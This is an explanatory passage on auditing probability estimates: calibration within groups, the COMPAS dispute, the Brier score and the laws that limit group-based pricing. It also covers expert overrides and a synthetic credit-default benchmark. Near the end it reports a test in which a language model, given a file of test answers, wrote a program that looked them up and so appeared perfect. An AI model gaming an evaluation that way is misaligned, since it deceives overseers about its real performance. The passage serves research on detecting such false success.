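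Researchers have begun to apply the same checks to language models' confidence in their answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) estimated the probability that answers from Qwen3-8B were correct, first calibrating the estimates within each topic. Among computer-security answers with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But of these answers, only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it did not.

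When Fedorova and colleagues extended the correction to groups based on the model's reasoning, the Brier score fell by a further 4.5–15.0% across four question sets. This suggests that an auditor of medical or legal predictions should look at how a model reached its answer as well as whom the answer concerns.

The records in such an audit are often less independent than they appear. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, point out that several answers to one prompt tend to share the same mistake, so their test for leftover errors treats each prompt, rather than each answer, as a separate observation. Likewise, if a hospital asks a model about each patient five times, the five answers about a patient should count as one observation.

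Faulty software can make calibration appear to differ between groups when it doesn't. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, withdrew an earlier finding that detectors of faked videos were worse calibrated for some demographic groups. The software had miscalculated ECE when using bins of equal size. Suppose a model gives everyone a 20% risk, 20% have the outcome, and the file lists everyone without the outcome first. All the predictions are tied, so the software fills the bins in file order. Most bins then contain only people without the outcome, and the last ones contain only people with it, which gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of 0.32. After the error was fixed, no group differed significantly, but the data covered only 70 people, so a real difference could have been missed. ECE is also hard to compare between groups of different sizes, because small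 samples inflate it.

Futami and Ishida address audits in which some outcomes are missing. For example, a clinic may have a list of diagnosed patients but no list of people it knows to be healthy. An auditor who knows the overall base rate can still calculate the rate in a group. Suppose 6% of a population has a disease, and women with a stated risk near 5% make up 20% of the population but 30% of the diagnosed patients. Their actual rate is 0.06 × 0.30 / 0.20 = 9%, so the model understates their risk. The method assumes that the diagnosed patients are typical of everyone with the disease. If doctors miss the disease more often in one group, the calculation will underestimate that group's risk.

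### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, was biased against Black defendants. It had compared the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with records of new charges over two years. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. The base rates in the table come from that paper, and the other figures come from ProPublica.

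| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled lower-risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two middle rows. A Black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a White one to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, relied on the last row, which shows that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores and colleagues added that the scores were calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

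Both sides had their facts right, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let p be a group's base rate. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the score flags, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives Chouldechova's identity:

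FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, because the first term, the odds p/(1 − p), is the only one that differs. The only exceptions are a score whose flags are never wrong and one that flags nobody who has the outcome. In Broward County, the odds were 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White defendants, so equal PPVs and FNRs would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

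The identity concerns a single cut-off, and a calibrated score can have different PPVs in two groups at the same cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed this gap by using average scores. Suppose that people with the outcome have an average score of a in both groups, and people without it have an average of b in both. If the score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate:

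p = pa + (1 − p)b, so p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1, b is 0 and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a score comes close to meeting all the conditions, either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

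A court cannot determine from the mathematics which property it should want. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can affect sentences. If a higher-risk label added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve, on average, about two and a half more undeserved months than White defendants who would not reoffend.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with a weather example. A forecaster gives every day an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days out of ten in the first and two out of ten in the second. Dry days in the rainy city have a much higher stated chance of rain than dry days in the other, but the forecasts could hardly be better because nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. Their medical example is Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering the stated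 risks for Ashkenazi Jews to equalise error rates between groups would give them false information about their health.

That defence is strong for telling someone about a risk but weaker for deciding whom to punish. A patient wants an accurate figure, but a defendant can reasonably object to a longer sentence based on what similar people did. The defence also assumes the records are right, but some of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect differences in policing.

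### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Several philosophers and lawyers have defended calibration by arguing that it gives a score the same meaning whatever a person's group. Brian Hedden, for example, argues that if a score were not calibrated by race, the same number would be different evidence about a Black defendant and a White one. Lily Hu rejects this argument in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Every defendant belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated by race may not be calibrated by age, neighbourhood or employment. Anyone who uses calibration by race to infer what one person's score means is assuming, without argument, that race is the right reference class for that person.

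After step 2 of the correction procedure above, the model is calibrated for both women and men, but its stated risks are still wrong for some subgroups of women. Among women with a stated risk of 5%, the true rate is 8% for those who smoke and 2% for those who don't. Hu notes that every imperfect model fails in some group, because someone could define a group as exactly the people it got wrong.

Hu's objection refutes a claim about individuals, but calibration within groups is still a useful test. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 30% goes with a 20% rate in one group and a 40% rate in another, a judge who knows this has an incentive to read the score differently depending on the defendant's group. Calibration by group removes that incentive. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a large collection, leaving out groups that nobody could have identified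 beforehand, such as the people the model happened to get wrong. If a model fails in a group that anyone can identify from its own data, it did not use information available to it, and that is worth knowing even if passing proves little about any one person.

### When an accurate rate is unlawful to use

Applying a group's rate to its members can be unlawful even when the rate is accurate. European Union law once let insurers charge women and men different prices if reliable statistics supported the difference. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court held that an open-ended exception conflicted with the law's aim of equal treatment; it did not find that the statistics were wrong.

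According to the Social Security Administration, 1.6% of men and 1.0% of women aged 65 die within a year. An insurer with equal numbers of each that had to charge everyone the same price for a year's cover would base it on 1.3%, so women would pay 30% more than their own rate implies and men 19% less. The price would match the risk of the insurer's customers as a whole but, by design, not that of either sex. Insurers in the EU may still use sex in internal calculations, such as how much money to hold in reserve.

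In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, and lenders cannot justify doing so with an accurate group default rate. The Act also restricts the use of age, but a statistically sound scoring system may consider it as long as applicants aged 62 or over are not marked down for their age.

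The main argument for such laws is that people can't choose their race or sex and shouldn't pay for what others in the group do. Past discrimination may also have caused the difference in rates. If a community has less wealth because lenders refused it mortgages for decades, using its higher default rate to refuse more loans prolongs the harm. The argument against such laws is that making insurance or credit cheaper for one group makes it more expensive for another, whose members have usually done nothing wrong either. The arguments for these laws are weaker in medicine, where a patient generally benefits from an accurate risk estimate.

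The law can also stop a lender from making the simplest correction, because steps 1 and 2 of the procedure above change people's scores based on their sex. A lender that finds such a gap has to look for information it can lawfully use that explains the gap, such as income or payment history, and calibrate on that instead.

A hidden gap between men and women can be found only if somebody has recorded the applicants' sex. American lenders generally may not ask loan applicants about race or sex, although they must ask mortgage applicants for monitoring purposes and may collect the information to test themselves. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. An institution can keep these records from influencing decisions by storing them apart from the model and giving only the auditor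 access.

When nobody has recorded race, auditors sometimes estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in the estimates make any real difference between groups look smaller. If an auditor misclassifies a random 20% of each of two equal-sized groups, a true gap of ten percentage points will look like six. Asking people directly, with their consent, gives a better audit, but it requires them to trust the institution with information that others have used against them.

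## When is a departure from the base rate information rather than error?

People in the same subgroup have different risks, so a useful model gives them different probabilities even when its average for the subgroup is right. Suppose 3% of a hospital's pneumonia patients die and a model gives one of them a 12% risk. Something in the patient's record may make death that much more likely, or the model may have reacted to a detail that doesn't affect the risk. That patient's outcome can't show which explanation is correct, but an auditor can check whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the higher estimate and whether patients with raised estimates die more often.

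### How departures affect the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the auditor groups the people who received the same stated probability:

calibration error = Σ (n_k / N)(p_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(o_k − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Here n_k is the number of people in group k, p_k is the probability stated for them, o_k is the share of them who had the outcome, N is the total number of people and ō is the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on how common the outcome is, so no model can change it. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed rates are from the overall rate.

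A model that always states the base rate puts everyone in one group. That group's observed rate is the overall rate, so resolution is zero and the Brier score equals the uncertainty. Departing from the base rate improves this score only if it adds more resolution than calibration error. The table shows four imaginary models for the same 1,000 patients, 30 of whom die.

| Model | Stated risks and deaths | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
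|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3% for all 1,000 (30 die) | 0 | 0 | 0.0291 |
| Informed | 12% for 100 (12 die), 2% for 900 (18 die) | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0282 |
| Noisy | 12% for 100 (3 die), 2% for 900 (27 die) | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0300 |
| Exaggerated | 30% for 100 (12 die), 0% for 900 (18 die) | 0.0036 | 0.0009 | 0.0318 |

The exaggerated model picks out the same high-risk patients as the informed one, and its stated risks average exactly 3%. It still has the worst score, because it overstates the difference between the groups. Recalibration could fix this by changing 30% to 12% and 0% to 2%. The noisy model has no information to recover, so the best correction is to give everyone 3% again.

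The informed model's advantage looks tiny because deaths are rare. The model's resolution is only 3% of the uncertainty, even though it identifies a group with six times the death rate of the rest. Auditors checking probabilities for rare outcomes should therefore report resolution separately.

### Is the evidence strong enough?

For a single estimate, the auditor can run Bayes' rule backwards, as with the man whose stated risk was 30%:

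implied likelihood ratio = odds of the stated probability / odds of the base rate

Raising an estimate from the base rate of 3% to 12% increases the odds from 0.031 to 0.136, so the model needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. If its explanation mentions only a sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, that sign supports a risk of about 4%, not 12%. The same check works for lowered estimates. Going from 3% to 1% requires evidence about three times as common among survivors as among patients who die.

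An explanation usually mentions several signs. The auditor can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signs are unrelated both among patients who die and among those who survive. Two unrelated signs with a ratio of 2.1 each would justify a 12% probability of death. If the two always occur together, the second adds no information, and the pair justifies only about 6%.

A model's explanation can also leave out what moved its estimate, as happened with the loan applicant in Pratama and Tseng's study. So this check can show that the stated reasons do not justify the number, but the number might still be right for other reasons.

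Double counting is harder to notice. It happens when the evidence for a departure has already helped to define the reference class. Suppose 60% of the pneumonia patients who die are over 80, compared with 20% of those who survive. Being over 80 then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the risk from 3% to 8.5%, which is the death rate among patients over 80. If a model starts from that 8.5% and then raises the risk again because the patient is 85, it gets about 22%. Each step looks reasonable, but the model has used the patient's age twice. (Being 85 rather than 81 may justify a further increase, but a much smaller one.)

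A base rate can already reflect a fact that isn't part of the reference class's definition. Doctors send patients to intensive care partly because their blood pressure is low, so the death rate in intensive care already includes much of the risk associated with low blood pressure. A lender's rating grade also reflects the borrower's income and debts, so a model that starts from the grade's default rate and then adds a full penalty for low income counts income twice and is too pessimistic. To avoid this, the auditor needs a likelihood ratio measured within the reference class, such as the frequency of low blood pressure among intensive-care patients who die divided by its frequency among those who survive.

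### How many people can be far above average?

A registry rate limits how many people can have a much higher risk. If the average risk is 3%, at most one person in ten can have a risk of 30% or more, because a tenth of the population at 30% already accounts for the whole 3%. In general:

largest possible share at or above a given risk = average risk / that risk

By this rule, at most a quarter of the patients can have a risk of 12% or more. The limit is usually lower because almost everyone has some risk. If everyone's risk is at least 1%, at most (3 − 1) / (30 − 1), or about 7%, of the patients can have a risk of 30% or more.

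The auditor needs only the model's estimates and the overall rate to apply this limit. In Zhan and colleagues' study, 16.1% of the cancer patients died, so at most 32% could have had a risk of death of 50% or more. Under one wording of the prompt, the language model gave 69% of them a risk that high. More than half of those estimates must have been too high, whatever was in the patients' records.

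The limit applies only to people similar to those used to calculate the base rate. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain are probably more likely than average to have heart disease, so it could be right to give a large share of them high probabilities. Staying within the limit is also weak evidence that a model's probabilities are accurate, since the exaggerated model in the table stays within it while giving a 30% risk to exactly one patient in ten.

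### Do the outcomes follow the departures?

With enough outcomes, the auditor can measure how much of each departure was warranted. A regression does this by starting from the base rate's log odds and adding the departure, also in log odds:

logit(observed risk) = a + logit(base rate) + d × [logit(stated probability) − logit(base rate)]

The departure is the logarithm of the implied likelihood ratio, so the equation is easier to read in odds:

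observed odds = eᵃ × base-rate odds × (implied likelihood ratio)ᵈ

The constant a captures any error that affects everyone equally, and d measures how far the outcomes follow the departures. If a is zero, different values of d would mean the following for patients whose risk a model raises from 3% to 12%.

| Coefficient d | What it means | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | The model reacts too little | 22% |
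| 1 | The departures are warranted | 12% |
| 0.5 | The model is right about the direction but overreacts | 6% |
| 0 | The departures are noise | 3% |
| −0.5 | The departures point the wrong way | 1.5% |

For a coefficient of 0.5, the auditor takes the square root of the implied likelihood ratio (4.4) to get 2.1. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 0.031 by 2.1 gives odds of 0.065, or a risk of about 6%.

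If everyone has the same base rate, d is the calibration slope, so the regression shows something new only when base rates differ. Suppose 1,000 borrowers are in a grade where 2% default and 1,000 are in a grade where 20% default. A model starts from the correct rate for each grade, but doubles the odds for a random half of each grade and halves them for the rest. Its AUROC would be about 0.73 and its calibration slope about 0.65, which suggests a useful model that is somewhat too extreme. But d would be 0, because all the useful information is in the grades. Stating each grade's rate would give the same AUROC.

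A moderate number of events can be enough to rule out noise. For the informed model above, 30 deaths would give a d of 1 with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.4. If a model raises the probability for everyone in a single class by the same amount, the regression can't detect the error, because there are no differences between departures to compare with the outcomes, but the observed-to-expected ratio can.

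*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses a different test, which doesn't depend on a formula for the risk, to check whether emergency doctors know anything useful that a standard score for gut bleeding leaves out. The test pairs patients who are alike on all nine facts in the score, then swaps the doctors' decisions to admit them or send them home within each pair. If the decisions contain no extra information, swapping them should make them more accurate about as often as it makes them less accurate.

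The records covered 3,617 patients, and the doctors admitted 86% of them. About 42% of all the patients needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. If an admission counts as correct only for these patients, the doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted patients with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time. It missed 2% of the patients who had one of these outcomes, compared with 1% for the doctors.

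Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the doctors' decisions made the results worse in 42 pairs, better in 2, and no different in the rest. The doctors therefore seem to have had useful information that the score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. For example, they could ask whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

Part of the result may arise because admission itself led to some of the bad outcomes it seemed to predict. A patient in hospital can have a procedure that counts as a bad outcome, while a patient at home is counted only after dying or returning to hospital. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure.

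An auditor can run the same test on a language model by pairing people with the same base rate, swapping the probabilities the model gave them, and checking whether the Brier score gets worse. That would show whether the departures contain information. The regression is still needed to show whether they are the right size.

### Removing irrelevant details

A departure based on real evidence should remain when the auditor deletes details irrelevant to the outcome. People often let such details influence their estimates. In Kahneman and Tversky's study of engineers and lawyers, people given a sketch written to be uninformative typically answered 50%, whatever the base rate.

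Suppose the base rate is 3%, and a model's estimate falls from 12% to 4% after the auditor deletes the patient's street name and a remark about the weather. About 80% of the departure has disappeared, measured in log odds. The auditor should choose the details in advance and check that they are irrelevant. A street name, for instance, may reveal a deprived neighbourhood where people are in worse health.

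The reverse check is to delete the evidence that matters, which should move the probability back towards the base rate. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on customer-support tickets. A written rule set each ticket's priority, partly according to the customer's service tier. Removing the line that gave the tier left two priorities that fitted the ticket equally well, so no priority should have received much more than 50%. Jev still gave its first choice 89% on average, while Kev, a family of open models with the same kind of output, gave between 28% and 51%.

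Restating the same priority rule in other words also changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, and the Kev models' by 12 to 18. Sharma and colleagues also found that Jev was generally underconfident on these tasks, so a model can be underconfident on average and still be far too confident when the deciding evidence is missing. These tasks used support tickets, so the size of the effects may be quite different for medical records.

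### Broken legs

Sometimes one unusual detail should outweigh everything else. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would keep to the formula. Moving from 90% to 1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 900, which a broken leg can plausibly provide because hardly anyone goes to the cinema on the day they break a leg. Formulas leave such facts out because they are too rare for anyone to estimate their effect from the data.

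In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl replied that people who are free to overrule a formula find more exceptions than there are. Suppose a formula predicts on 1,000 evenings that someone will go to the cinema, and is wrong on 100 of them, including 10 because of a broken leg. An expert spots all 10 broken legs, but also overrules the formula on 100 other evenings for no good reason. The expert corrects the 10 errors and about 9 more by luck, but turns about 91 correct predictions into wrong ones, so total errors rise from 100 to about 172. Overruling 90% predictions reduces errors only if the expert is right more than half the time.

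Studies of criminal risk scores mostly support this reply. Many systems let an officer move an offender to a higher or lower risk category than the score indicates. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) describes a study of 38,689 offenders in which the AUROC was 0.740 for the score and 0.456 for the override. The comparison is a little unfair, because most offenders get no override and so tie with one another, which keeps the override's AUROC near 0.5. But a value below 0.5 suggests that the overrides pointed slightly the wrong way. Another study found that overrides improved prediction, but only 19 of its offenders had one.

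Most overrides of a risk score raise the risk category. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that overrides made the score less accurate, especially for sexual offenders, whose risk the assessors raised too much. The assessors had also relied on characteristics unrelated to reoffending.

Some overrides may be decisions about supervision rather than predictions. Frechette and Lussier analyzed 15,744 offenders in Quebec and concluded that officers tended to override the score when it didn't seem to match how an offender needed to be managed. An officer might agree that the risk of a serious crime is 10% and still want close supervision because the harm would be so great. An auditor should therefore ask for the probability and the decision separately.

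Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on releasing defendants before trial. They counted missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct. Judges who detain more people see less misconduct regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so they could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

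Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, so human judgment sometimes adds information.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so an auditor could not have told them apart by counting overrides. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. The worse judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, with no measurable benefit. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the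 worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

If a language model sees only the facts that a formula already uses, its departures from the formula can improve the estimate only where the formula uses those facts badly. If it also reads the doctor's notes, it may find a fact that justifies a departure, like the broken leg, but it will also find many more details to overreact to.

### What surgeons add to a risk score

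Surgeons often judge risk by mentally combining everything they know about a patient. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of such judgments, covering 33,657 patients. For deaths around the time of surgery, the surgeons' C-statistics (another name for the AUROC) ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, so they were fairly good at ranking patients by risk. But they overestimated the risk of death in five of the six studies that allowed a comparison.

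One explanation is that the surgeons were thinking of a longer period than the researchers measured. The table shows predicted deaths divided by observed deaths, the inverse of the observed-to-expected ratio.

| Patients | At 30 days | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 181 heart or chest patients | 1.97 | 1.09 at 180 days |
| 5,099 heart or chest patients | 1.64 | 0.76 at one year |
| 537 leg amputation patients, consultants' estimates | 1.81 | 1.24 at one year |

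In the two studies of heart and chest surgery, the surgeons weren't told which period to consider, and their single estimate fitted a later date better. But in the amputation study, surgeons gave separate estimates for 30 days and one year, and the 30-day estimate was still far too high, so confusion about the period can't explain the whole error. Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons may also exaggerate the risk to be safe, or more readily remember patients who died than those who did well.

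In all nine studies that compared how well surgeons and scoring tools predicted deaths, at least one tool ranked patients by risk better than the surgeons did. But the surgeons seem to have had information that the tools did not capture, because in all five studies that combined the surgeon's estimate with a score, the combination ranked patients better than the score alone, by 0.04 on average.

In the amputation study, the SORT score predicted 55% as many deaths as occurred, the surgeons predicted 181%, and the two combined predicted 85%. The combination ranked patients by risk better than SORT alone (C-statistic 0.77 versus 0.72) but slightly worse than the consultants alone (0.79). The gains from combining are small and uncertain, and in one of the five studies the researchers tested the combined model on the same patients they had used to tune it.

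A hospital can use estimates that are too high on average if it corrects for that bias and gives them the right weight. It may also know which cases to use them for. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgment improved predictions for particular cases that could be identified beforehand.

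### Cases with a known probability

With real patients and borrowers, an auditor sees outcomes but never the probabilities behind them. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid this problem by inventing the cases, so that they can calculate the right probability for each one. In their credit test, a model reads a short memo about an imaginary company and estimates the chance that it will default within a year. A fixed rule decides the outcome. The company defaults if:

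cash generation + cash buffer + refinancing + R < debt service + principal due

R is a random adjustment that cannot be learned from any memo. It is 0 in 76% of cases, +1 or −1 in 9% each, and +3 or −3 in 3% each.

One memo describes a healthcare company in a recession. The company has strong cash flow, little access to refinancing and moderate debt payments, and three customers provide 80.7% of its revenue. Under the rule, these facts give it 5.5 units of cash, no refinancing and 2 units of debt service, which leaves 3.5 units. The memo doesn't mention the cash buffer or the principal due, so the probability of default has to be averaged over the possible values of both. The table gives the chance of default for each combination of the two.

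| Cash buffer | No principal problem: 1 unit due (48% likely) | 3 units due (27% likely) | 6 units due (25% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (45% likely) | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| 3 units (27% likely) | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 5 units (28% likely) | 0% | 0% | 3% |

For example, a company with a buffer of 1 and a principal of 6 has 4.5 units to pay 6, so it defaults unless R is +3. Weighting every cell by its probability gives:

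0.27 × 0.45 × 3% + 0.25 × (0.45 × 97% + 0.27 × 12% + 0.28 × 3%) = 12.3%

The base rate in this invented world is 21.1%, but a model given this memo should put this company's probability at 12.3%. Without the memo, that answer would be wrong. If the memo also revealed a small buffer and a large repayment, the right probability would be 97%.

Every memo also contains eight irrelevant facts, such as the number of employees and the number of charts in the company's report. An auditor can change these without changing the right answer, and doesn't have to decide which details in a real record are irrelevant.

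Dai and colleagues tested eight decision models like Jev and eight ordinary language models on the credit memos and on two other invented worlds, one about peer review and one about AI systems leaking secrets. Each model faced 900 test cases in each world and saw 25 example memos with their outcomes before each case. The credit memos in this comparison included the principal due but not the cash buffer.

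The score was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the true probability p with the stated probability q:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The score is zero only when the stated probability equals the true probability. For the healthcare company, stating the base rate of 21.1% scores 0.026, and stating 50% scores 0.32. Luck in the outcome can't affect the score because the formula uses the true probability.

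Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest average error on the credit memos and in the secrets world, and GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest in peer review. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest in every world, with a list price for input one hundredth of Sonnet's. Decision models produced 10 of the 14 results that no other model beat on both price and accuracy. More expensive models did not reliably give better probabilities, though the researchers did not test whether the differences between models were larger than chance would produce.

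Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna were each tested with between 0 and 50 example memos, and the effects were mixed. On the credit memos, both models improved, Jev more than Luna. In peer review, Jev's error fell from 0.248 to 0.203, but Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Always stating the acceptance rate of 24.1% would have given an error of about 0.36, so with 50 examples Luna did worse than the base rate. It may have treated chance patterns in the examples as rules, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

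Knowing the true probabilities also helps detect false success. In a separate test, the researchers had Luna write prediction programs and in some runs gave it a file containing the test answers. One credit program looked up the answers and matched all 500 recorded outcomes, which would have made it look perfect on real data. But its yes-or-no predictions had an expected accuracy of 96.1% when judged against the true probabilities, below the 97.5% that the best possible use of the memos would achieve.

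The companies and the rule are invented, so these results don't measure how accurately a model estimates real default rates. A model that predicts real defaults well could score badly if the rule differs from how businesses actually fail. The memos also use fixed phrases, which makes them easier to read than real financial documents.

The benchmark is useful for testing the audit methods themselves. Dai and colleagues measured multicalibration error by sorting companies into groups, such as retailers in a recession, and into ten ranges of stated probability. For each combination of group and range, they multiplied the average gap between outcome and stated probability by the combination's share of all companies, then reported the largest result. The true probabilities have zero error by this measure, but the researchers' estimates of that error from recorded outcomes were above zero at every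 sample size they tried. The estimates shrank as the samples grew.

Chance inflates the multicalibration error, as it does the expected calibration error (ECE). The credit test measured hundreds of gaps across 45 groups and the whole population, so the largest was bound to be well above zero by chance. An auditor who finds a positive multicalibration error should therefore simulate outcomes from the model's probabilities to see how large the error would be if those probabilities were all correct.

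The weighting can also hide serious errors in small groups. A gap of 30 percentage points among 1% of companies counts the same as a gap of 3 points among 10% of them. An auditor who cares about a small group should report its gap unweighted, with an interval that reflects how few cases the group contains.
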